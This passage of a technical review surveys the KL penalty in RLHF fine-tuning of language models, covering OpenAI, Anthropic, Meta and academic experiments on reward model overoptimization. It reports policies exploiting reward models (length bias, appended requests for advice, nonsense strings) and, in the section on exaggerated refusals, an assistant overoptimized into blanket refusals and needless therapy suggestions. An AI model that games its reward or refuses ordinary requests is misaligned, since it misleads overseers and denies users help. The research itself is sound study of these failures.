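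The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. In the 2019 run without a penalty, the policy produced the same nonsense for different book excerpts. Here the reward model evidently still scored summaries that fitted the post above ones that didn't, so the policy had to stay on the post's subject, though it distorted nearly everything else.

Tests of the final reward models suggest that some of the template came from a learned preference for requests for advice. OpenAI took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher 66 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake about a quarter of the time. Around two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and many of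 those writers did want advice, so a request for help was often a sign of a faithful summary. The pleas in the overoptimized text look like an exaggeration of that pattern, although the policy was trained against an earlier reward model than the ones tested here.

The reward models also had a bias toward length. The team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other labelers compare the versions. When the edited version was shorter, people preferred it 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time (66 percent according to an appendix). When the edited version was longer, people preferred it and the model scored it higher at about the same rate, 89 percent. People liked longer summaries too, but the model scored good cuts too low, so a policy could gain reward by never making them.

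### Selecting summaries without PPO

Overoptimization can also occur without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and only the one ranked highest by a scoring rule is kept. Stiennon and colleagues used up to 2,048 samples and compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one.

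When summaries were chosen by ROUGE, quality improved only slightly before declining. It peaked sooner than with any of the three reward models, and at a substantially lower preference rate. One of those reward models was trained on only about three quarters of the final data. A learned reward is therefore a better target than word overlap, but optimizing it too far can still lower quality.

The comparison also makes KL divergence harder to use as a measure of risk. At the same average reward, labelers found PPO's summaries about as good as those from best-of-N, but the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the supervised model. Even with 2,048 samples, best-of-N has a KL divergence of less than 7 nats. Some of PPO's drift apparently neither raises the reward nor harms the summaries, and a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

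Closeness to the reference model is also not a sign of quality in itself. When labelers compared pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, they chose the one with the higher probability under that model 54 percent of the time. For pairs from the trained policy, the figure was 47 percent, slightly below chance. The log π_ref term in the penalty rewards this probability. Once a policy writes competent summaries, the reason for the penalty must be that it keeps them in a region where the reward model is accurate.

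### Gaps in the training data

The reward model in the central test was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Roughly four fifths of them involved only human-written summaries and samples from supervised models. Only 2,599 included a summary from a PPO policy, and that policy had drifted just 1.8 nats from its supervised model. Some others included best-of-N samples, but even the most selective version was only 3.2 nats away. The reward model therefore had no training data on how people would judge summaries from a policy at 250 nats.

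The team filled part of this gap before training its final policies. It added more than 8,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19 nats, for a total of nearly 65,000. The final policies, at 18 and 14 nats, therefore stayed within the range of KL divergence that labelers had already covered. This helps explain why a divergence of 18 nats did no obvious harm, although it doesn't guarantee that the reward model was accurate, since two policies can drift equally far in different directions.

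Accuracy on held-out comparisons would not have revealed the gap. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, which makes extra comparisons look barely useful. But that accuracy is averaged over summaries like those already in the dataset, while PPO searches for the summaries that score highest.

### How a single comparison can produce an extreme score

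Rare responses cause problems even when the training data includes them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, explain this with an example of three possible responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Labelers compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. Labelers are not perfectly consistent, so response 1 wins each comparison with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent.

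The thousand comparisons work well. Response 1 wins about 731 of them, and the reward model fits the data best when its score is log(731/269), or 1 point, above response 2's, which is correct. The single comparison has a 27 percent chance of going to response 3. If it does, the training loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r₃ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A 1-point lead for response 3 gives a loss of 0.31, a 5-point lead gives 0.007, and a 10-point lead gives 0.00005. The loss always shrinks as the lead grows, so no finite score minimizes it. If response 1 had won, the same loss would have pushed response 3's score toward minus infinity. That would also be wrong, but it would do little damage because a policy avoids responses with low scores.

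Suppose training stops when response 3 leads response 1 by 5 points, and the reference model assigns a probability of about 0.5 to each of responses 1 and 2, and 0.001 to response 3. Under the formula for the optimal policy, one unlucky label makes the true reward rise and then fall as β decreases. At β = 2, the true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.61. At β = 0.5, the policy gives response 3 more than 97 percent of the time, and the true reward drops to 0.02.

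Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. Suppose there are n comparisons, and each involves response 3 with probability 1/n. Response 3 has about a 37 percent chance of appearing exactly once, and then a 27 percent chance of winning. So there is at least a 9 percent chance that the fitted reward is arbitrarily bad and a policy with no KL restraint settles on a worthless response. More comparisons don't help in this construction, because response 3 becomes rarer as n grows. If the possible responses and their frequencies were fixed, enough data would eventually correct every score. Language is closer to the theorem's case, since a larger sample always includes new sentences that appear only once.

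The probability of 0.09 applies to a single rare response. If 20 such responses are each compared once with a better one, the chance that at least one wins by luck is about 85 percent, and optimization then finds that response.

A real reward model is a neural network that scores similar responses alike, so one label can't push a single score to infinity. It also trains only briefly. Stiennon and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, and Zhu and colleagues give a reason this helps. After one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, that difference is about 461 for response 1 and 1 for response 3, so the unlucky label would do no harm.

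Their own remedy instead softens the labels by moving each one part of the way toward the reward model's current prediction after every pass through the data. Scores for frequently compared responses settle before the labels have changed much. For rarely compared responses, the labels drift toward 50–50 first, and the scores stay near their starting point.

The team tested this with PPO on a 125-million-parameter policy, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and measure the true reward. With ordinary reward models, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with softened labels it kept rising. β was only 0.001 in these runs, so the improvement came from the reward model's training rather than a tighter limit on drift. When the team repeated the experiment on Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed only slightly in accuracy on held-out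 comparisons, but the policies trained against them differed significantly in true reward.

These runs isolate random error, because the simulated labels were noisy but not systematically biased. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overoptimization, and it probably did in OpenAI's experiment, where the later reward models consistently undervalued shorter summaries. The early reward model also had no labels for text like the 250-nat summaries, so their high scores came from extrapolation.

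## InstructGPT in 2022: the penalty becomes standard and its strength is tuned

OpenAI's earlier experiments each trained a policy for one narrow task. For InstructGPT, it applied the method to the full range of customer prompts, from requests for stories to questions about code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained all three against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, with β fixed at 0.02. Labelers preferred the largest policy's responses to those of the original GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the smallest policy's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

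The training objective adds a new term, γ E[ log π(z) ], to the penalized reward. The average is over passages z from the internet text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-3, so the term rewards the policy for still predicting such text well, with weight γ. Policies trained with γ = 0 are called "PPO" and those with γ = 27.8 "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT usually refers to the PPO-ptx models. The team included the KL penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model, and added the pretraining term after early runs damaged other abilities.

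### Human ratings at different values of β

To find the best β, the team trained policies with a range of values and asked labelers to rate the responses from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The KL penalty was still needed even though these runs included the pretraining term, which trains the model to predict ordinary text.

At β = 2, each nat of divergence from the supervised model subtracts 2 points from the reward. A response that scores 2 points higher than another is predicted to be preferred 88 percent of the time. Few changes to a response raise its score that much, so the policy stays near the supervised model and learns little from the comparisons. At β = 0.02, one point of reward offsets 50 nats, or 0.1 nats per token in a 500-token response. InstructGPT's responses could run to about 1,000 tokens, compared with 48 for the Reddit summaries.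 Divergence adds up over tokens, which may be why the best β was lower than the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues had used.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) derives a similar trade-off from the formula for the optimal policy. It compares the policy that a flawed reward model produces with the one that a perfect reward model would. For each response, the gap depends on the difference between exp(r\*/β) and exp(r/β), where r\* is the true reward and r is the reward model's score. At β = 0.02, overrating a response by 0.1 points multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 150, while at β = 2 the same error raises them by 5 percent. But a large β weakens the effect of accurate scores too. The derivation leaves out the rescaling factor Z(x), which differs between the two policies, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

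The sweep adds evidence for the penalty from human ratings of a general assistant, which neither earlier experiment had. But it is less informative than the 2020 summarization test because the paper plots ratings against β rather than KL divergence. The low rating at β = 0 could come from obvious nonsense or from subtler exploitation of the reward model.

The team also checked whether its policies had learned only the preferences of particular labelers. New labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Both groups came from the same two hiring companies, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

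Even with β near its best value, the policy kept some habits that its training had probably rewarded. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI's researchers suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, a preference the reward model had apparently learned too broadly.

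### Benchmark losses that a larger β did not repair

PPO made the policies better at following instructions but worse on several standard tests. The team called this loss of other abilities an "alignment tax". The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. SQuADv2 asks questions about a paragraph, some of them unanswerable. DROP requires counting or comparing facts in a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a description.

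| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1 score) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1 score) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The supervised model in the table is a separate baseline, not the reference model for the penalty. The team made the reference model by fine-tuning GPT-3 more briefly and mixing in 10 percent pretraining data.

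A stronger KL penalty seemed like the simplest way to restore the lost abilities, since the original GPT-3 had them. The team tried it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without the pretraining term and with GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

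The pretraining term worked much better. On the same small model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the drops in score on both tests. Raising γ lowered the reward somewhat but hardly changed human ratings, and a γ of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes.

The pretraining term recovered only part of the lost performance. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO, and the pretraining term raised it only to 15.2. The separate supervised baseline scored 15.8, which suggests that much of the loss came from imitating the labelers' demonstrations. The benefit also faded when the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

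The pretraining term doubled the training time, because the team used eight pretraining passages for every PPO episode. It also reduced PPO's gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest PPO model gave true and informative answers 52 percent of the time in one test format, compared with 29 percent when the pretraining term was added. Internet text contains many of those misconceptions, so training on it probably revived them.

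### Why the penalty missed the losses

The KL penalty measures drift only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. But the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that improves its stories can also change how it answers reading-comprehension questions from DROP, and the penalty doesn't measure that change.

InstructGPT's training prompts rarely resembled the tests. Nearly half were requests to generate text such as stories, while only 2.6 percent were questions to answer from a supplied text and 1.9 percent were requests to extract information. Raising β therefore held the policy closer to GPT-3 mainly on the kinds of requests customers made. The pretraining term trains the policy directly on a far wider range of text.

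The two terms also measure drift in opposite directions. As Chaudhari and colleagues show, training a model to predict a body of text is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence of the data from the model. If D is the distribution of pretraining passages and H(D) is its entropy, then

E[ log π(z) ] = −H(D) − KL(D ‖ π)

and H(D) does not depend on the policy. The average here runs over the data, so the policy loses reward whenever it makes existing text unlikely. The KL penalty is lenient about lost variety, and dropping half of the reference model's responses costs only 0.69 nats. Measured in the other direction, the same loss is infinite.

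OpenAI's experiment changed the text and the direction together, so it cannot separate their effects. The choice of reference model is an unlikely explanation, since the penalty failed with both GPT-3 and the supervised model as references.

### How the recipe spread

Meta kept the KL penalty for the chat versions of Llama 2, its openly released language models. *Llama 2* (2023) cites OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT papers and reports that the penalty helped keep training stable and reduced cases where the reward model gave high scores but people gave low ones. Meta used β = 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. As a second safeguard, it tested each policy on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training.

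*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023), followed InstructGPT's procedure more closely and adapted it to two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They lacked the pretraining data for their 7-billion-parameter model, so they used its supervised fine-tuning data for the extra term. They set β to 0.1, subtracted half the penalty from the helpfulness reward and added the other half to the harm score. The objective is the helpfulness reward minus λ times the harm score, all divided by 1 + λ. The penalty's effective coefficient is therefore (β/2)(1 + λ)/(1 + λ) = β/2, or 0.05, whatever the value of λ.

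Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, using the policy from the previous round as the reference model for each new round. Their penalty therefore limited drift within each round but not the total drift from the original supervised model.

The penalty also became a default setting in software. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for the PPO code in the TRL library, says that OpenAI's summarization work heavily inspired the design. In version 0.11.4, β started at 0.2, and a controller adjusted it to bring the KL divergence toward 6. If the user supplied no reference model, the software created one. The documentation's basic example sets only a model name and a learning rate, so anyone who followed it trained with the default KL penalty.

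A later version of the Hugging Face documentation lists PPO among the library's experimental features, but the trainer still subtracts the KL penalty and still uses a copy of the policy as the reference model if none is provided. According to the documentation, the penalized reward should keep rising if training works as intended. Checking this is useful for finding bugs, but the penalized reward can also rise in an overoptimized run.

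Later work kept the penalty. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, presents the KL-penalized objective as the way PPO fine-tuning works and says the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking and keep text coherent. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) used a penalty with GRPO, a newer algorithm, to train Llama 3.2 models in scientific argumentation. Its β could vary only between 0.02 and 0.15, so the penalty was never turned off.

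The values of β in these projects are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales. Doubling every score from a reward model has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores to a convenient zero point. Meta's team whitened its scores, partly to balance them against the penalty; whitening normally means rescaling to a standard spread. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares five open implementations of PPO, three of which normalized their rewards. A β copied from one project to another may therefore impose a much stronger or weaker limit than it did in the first.

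### Reasons for its popularity

The strongest practical reason for the KL penalty's adoption is probably that it requires few extra resources. The reference model needs no training and only has to run once over responses the policy has already generated. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, generating responses took more than 95 percent of PPO's training time, so everything else, including this extra pass, took less than 5 percent. The main added requirement is memory for a second copy of the model. The penalty also needs no data beyond the prompts. InstructGPT's pretraining term repaired damage that the penalty could not, but it doubled the training time and required a body of text that outside developers often did not have.

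The penalty is easy to adjust because a single number sets its strength. InstructGPT's two best values differ by a factor of two, and the two values it reports as failures, 0 and 2, are far from both, so a developer in a similar setting had some room for error. Tuning is not quite as easy as this suggests, because the right value depends on the scale and quality of the reward model.

Another attraction is that the penalized objective has a known optimum, π\*. The formula made possible direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO. Its starting point is the formula for π\* solved for the reward. For two responses to the same prompt, the rescaling factor Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. If people preferred response y₁ to y₂, DPO can therefore train the policy directly with the loss

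−log σ( β log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

DPO's loss is the reward model's usual loss, with β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model in place of the score. Developers who moved from PPO to DPO therefore kept the reference model and β, even though they no longer subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The optimal policy π\* is mathematically convenient, but it is only as good as the reward model.

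The penalty also prevents failures that developers would notice at once. Without it, Ziegler and colleagues' policy repeated one nonsensical string, and InstructGPT was rated poorly at β = 0. The penalty has been less effective against subtler failures, such as the hedging and the lost benchmark scores, and it does not guarantee stable training. When OpenAI's team left out the pretraining term, every 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

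### The best β and the size of the reward model

OpenAI trained every InstructGPT policy against the same reward model, so its sweep could not show how the best β changes with the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested this with a 13-billion-parameter policy and two reward models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained both reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. They then trained the policy at several values of β and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks.

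With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, average performance dropped steeply as β shrank. The 70-billion-parameter model still worked well at smaller values, and it reached a higher average at a smaller β than the 13-billion-parameter model did. The researchers think this is because larger reward models are harder to overoptimize. A separate test is consistent with that explanation. When each reward model chose the best of 16 responses from the supervised model, the smaller one raised the average score by 5.8 points and the larger one by 10.3.

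The scale of the rewards is a possible alternative explanation. The team did not normalize the rewards, and reward models can have very different output ranges. If the larger model's scores were closer together, training would need a smaller β to allow the same drift. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help separate the two explanations.

The best β also depended on the test. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, performance was highest at the lowest β plotted. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as β decreased. The reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so stronger optimization continued to raise AlpacaEval 2 scores after GSM8k accuracy had begun to fall.

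The benchmarks also diverged with longer training. When the team extended training with the larger reward model from one pass through the prompts to three, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but GSM8k accuracy peaked after one pass. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum length, the policy scored highest after half a pass. Choosing by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have meant using the weakest penalty and the longest run.

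## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: PPO with almost no penalty

Soon after InstructGPT, Anthropic published an RLHF assistant that used a KL penalty one twentieth as strong as InstructGPT's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Anthropic's crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful response, while those working on harmlessness tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one. The main dataset contained about 140,000 comparisons, almost all between responses from 52-billion-parameter models. The team trained reward models, which it calls preference models, and policies in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion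 parameters. The reference model was a language model trained to behave as if a long prompt of exemplary dialogues always preceded the conversation. It was not fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

### The price of drift at β = 0.001

The KL divergence in these runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A response that scores 0.1 points higher than another has a predicted 52.5 percent chance of being preferred, while one that scores a full point higher has a 73 percent chance. On the Elo scale, the chess rating system that Anthropic used to compare models, a 0.1-point difference in reward equals a lead of 17 points. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a KL divergence of 100 nats would have subtracted 2 points from the reward.

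At β = 0.001, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty can't be what kept these policies below 100 nats.

A divergence of 100 nats is also fairly mild when spread over Anthropic's maximum of 128 tokens. It makes a typical token about 2.2 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. By comparison, OpenAI's overoptimized summaries diverged by 250 nats over 48 tokens.

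Bai and colleagues report no comparison with β = 0, so their remark is a conjecture, and InstructGPT's labelers had given poor ratings to policies trained without the penalty. But Anthropic's larger models kept their other abilities with almost no penalty. On seven standard tests, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models generally improved when the prompt contained no solved examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. Only the small models got worse. Anthropic did not use InstructGPT's pretraining term, although its tests did not include the reading-comprehension and translation tasks on which InstructGPT's performance had fallen most.

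### Two reward models from split data

To look for overoptimization without collecting new human judgements, Anthropic's team split the comparisons randomly in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They used PPO to optimize a policy against a "train" model from one half, then scored its responses with a "test" model from the other half, which had no influence on the policy's training. To make the two models' scores comparable, the team first subtracted each model's average score on a common set of responses.

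They ran the test in two versions. In one, policies of all seven sizes trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gave 49 sets of scores per version.

The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the train model gave higher scores than the test model. In the main example, the gap opened after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward models become easier to exploit at high scores, and that large reward models are more robust than small ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

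The comparison between sizes is imperfect. The small policies were unstable, and the team cut some runs short. The small policies' responses also differed from the text used to train all the reward models, which came from 52-billion-parameter models. Another piece of evidence is that large test models separate good policies from bad ones more sharply. This shows that they discriminate better, which is slightly different from being hard to exploit.

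A simple decomposition shows which errors the test can detect. Let r\* be the true reward, s an error that both reward models share, and e₁ and e₂ the errors peculiar to each. Then

train score = r\* + s + e₁

test score = r\* + s + e₂

and the gap between them is e₁ − e₂. The policy learns to produce responses with a high e₁, while e₂ has no reason to rise with it, so the gap grows. The shared error s cancels. A policy could earn its entire reward from s, and the two scores would still agree.

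The test is therefore good at catching the kind of error that Zhu and colleagues described, in which one unlucky label gives a rare response an extreme score, because that label falls in only one half of the data. It would miss a labeling habit like the preference for copied summaries in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, because both models would learn it from the labelers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments "are not conclusive" for this reason.

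Their own data contained errors of this kind. Crowdworkers often preferred responses that included broken web links. The reward models also scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance.

Later work suggests that reward models often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that optimizing against one reward model may not raise the score from another trained on the same data, so errors specific to one model also matter a great deal. Averaging several models helped, especially when they had been pretrained separately, but some exploits survived because every model made similar mistakes. Such mistakes can come from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, start with different leanings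 between words of agency, such as achievement, and words of communion, such as affection. Training on more comparisons usually shrank the difference, but in one set of reward models it was still striking after more than 630,000. Anthropic's train and test models probably shared pretraining as well as labelers, so the gap between their scores is best read as a minimum estimate of how far the reward overstated quality.

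### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

Bai and colleagues plotted the reward against the square root of the KL divergence and got nearly straight lines for much of training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. Policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model followed roughly parallel lines, which suggested that a large policy's progress might be predictable from a small one's.

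They explain the pattern with a series expansion around the starting policy. Suppose training changes the probability of each response from π_ref(y) to π_ref(y)·(1 + εh(y)). The function h gives the direction of the change and averages to zero under the reference model, while the small number ε gives its size. With averages taken over the reference model's responses,

gain in reward = ε · E[ r h ]

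KL divergence ≈ (ε²/2) · E[ h² ]

The gain is proportional to ε because nobody has optimized the starting policy for this reward, so some small changes must improve it. The divergence has no term proportional to ε because it is at its minimum, zero, when the policies are identical. Doubling ε therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. The largest gain for a given divergence comes from raising each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. That gain is σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model.

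Bai and colleagues infer that most of RLHF stays in the region where the policy changes little, but this is hard to accept for whole responses. At a KL divergence of 50 nats, a typical response is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so a small-change approximation no longer holds.

There is another route to the same straight line. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimal policy's gain over the reference model is exactly

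β · ( KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*) )

The formula for π\* gives log(π\*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. The identity follows from averaging this over the optimal policy's responses and over the reference model's, then subtracting the second average from the first. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed, each of the two divergences equals σ²/(2β²). The gain is then σ²/β, which is again σ√(2·KL), at any distance from the reference model. A straight line of reward against √KL is therefore weak evidence that the policy has changed only a little.

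Anthropic's team also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form if extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference model as in a bell curve, or rarer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found in tests on safety and summarization that PPO runs fall well below the best possible reward.

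These results all concern the score being optimized. The line can stay straight while the true reward falls, so a straight line doesn't guarantee quality.

The relation does help show how little β = 0.001 restrained the policy. If the reward gain is a√KL, the penalized reward is a√KL − β·KL, which peaks at a divergence of (a/2β)². Suppose a policy gains 3 points in its first 100 nats, so a = 0.3. The penalized reward would then peak at about 56 nats with β = 0.02, and at 22,500 nats with β = 0.001. No policy would follow this relation that far, but the calculation confirms that something other than the penalty ended Anthropic's runs.

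### Exaggerated refusals

Early in the project, many of the policies gave the same overcautious response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. To find out why, the team tracked the reward separately for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The policy's helpfulness scores were still in the middle of the range found in the comparison data, but its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. The policy was therefore overoptimized for harmlessness while still underoptimized for helpfulness.

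Anthropic's data collection method made this likely. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness task chose the *more harmful* response, and the conversation continued from that response. The data showed in detail what to avoid but contained little about how to handle a dangerous request well, for example by explaining what is wrong with it. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored about as well as any response could.

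A stronger KL penalty would probably have done little about this, because a refusal is ordinary text. If the reference model already refused 5 percent of the time, a policy that always refused in the same words would add about log 20, or 3 nats, to the KL divergence. Even at InstructGPT's β, that would lower the reward by only 0.06 points. Anthropic's team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response to harmful requests.

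### Fresh comparisons from the latest policy

Bai and colleagues blamed the reward models' weakness at high scores on a lack of data in that range. To fix this, they let crowdworkers talk to the best current policy, added the resulting comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined set. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks. RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse. All 22,000 comparisons collected this way concerned helpfulness, so the procedure did not address the refusals.

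To test the method, the team trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models. The other used an even mixture from three sources: the earliest models, the same models with a reward model picking the best of several samples, and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Better data therefore helped even when the amount stayed the same, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the RLHF policies' responses and how much from the best-of-several samples.

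The reward model remained unreliable even with fresh data. As training went on, crowdworkers rated the policies higher, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues traced much of this gap to a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy added one response to an existing dialogue, whereas in the human tests the competing models had also written the earlier turns. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions were closer to the human ratings but still too high.

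Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy more systematically, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds at β = 0.0001, a tenth of Anthropic's value. After one round, the true reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the last.

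The best procedure in these runs was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart the policy from the supervised model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after they had overoptimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already derived a formula for the benefit of repeated rounds.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the simulated judge's new labels are always right because the judge defines the true reward. Human labelers, however, may repeat a mistake in every round, as OpenAI's did with copied summaries in 2019.

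### Two replications that disagree

Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance reached the opposite conclusion about the penalty in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, mostly on Chinese conversations. With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss stabilized, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores. The signs of this were longer responses and a rising KL divergence, neither of which was visible in the reward curve.

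Zheng and colleagues then added constraints one at a time. Limiting the size of the rewards or advantages steadied training for a while, but longer runs still risked the same collapse. A KL penalty on each token, with β = 0.05, kept training stable. An entropy bonus could also keep it stable, but changing the bonus's clipping threshold by 10 percent made the run fail. They cite Anthropic's β of 0.001 but found the KL constraint "critical to the stability of PPO".

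These comparisons relied mainly on training curves, and the researchers did not train each version to its best result. They are good evidence that the penalty prevented collapse in this set-up, but weaker evidence about which β gives the best responses, since reducing the penalty increased both reward and drift.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, found that they could drop the penalty altogether. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. In this study, a frozen matrix of 16.8 million numbers received a correction defined by about 65,000. The trained parameters made up 0.2 percent of the model.

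A group of language models compared each policy's responses with those of an OpenAI model on 805 prompts. The policy trained without a penalty won 48.2 percent of the time. The policy trained with the standard KL penalty at β = 0.02 won 46.7 percent, and one trained with a version that never lets a token's penalty go below zero won 47.5 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest of these three is small, about 12 prompts. The supervised model had won 37 percent.

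After 180 steps, the unpenalized policy's KL divergence was six times that of the policy with the standard penalty. In a test of factual accuracy, the policies wrote short biographies. The unpenalized policy's responses were longer, and 38.4 percent of its claims were correct, compared with 39.4 percent for a policy with a KL penalty and 39.7 percent for the supervised model.

### What limited drift in each case

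Anthropic's policies had several restraints besides the penalty. The learning rate was one hundredth of the pretraining rate, responses were short, and PPO's clipping limited each update. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL divergence from the starting model, even at β = 0. This effect is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Zheng and colleagues also used clipping, and changing its range made little difference and did not stabilize their runs.

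The quality of the reward model is a more promising explanation for the disagreement. Anthropic's largest reward model had 52 billion parameters and was trained on about 140,000 comparisons. Zheng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 30,000 comparisons for their Chinese experiments. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* likewise found that a larger reward model allowed a smaller β. But Anthropic's and Zheng's projects differed in too many other ways, including language and training length, to confirm this explanation.

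In the LoRA study, Sun and colleagues suggest that freezing most of the weights restrained the model in place of the penalty. They lacked the hardware to test this by training the full model without a penalty. Short training may also explain why they could do without one. Their main results come from 100 steps of 256 responses each, about 26,000 in total, whereas the gap between Anthropic's two reward models opened at around 150,000. Even so, win rates were highest at divergences of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token and fell beyond that, so they recommend stopping early.

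## The 2022 synthetic reward experiment: the penalty acts like early stopping

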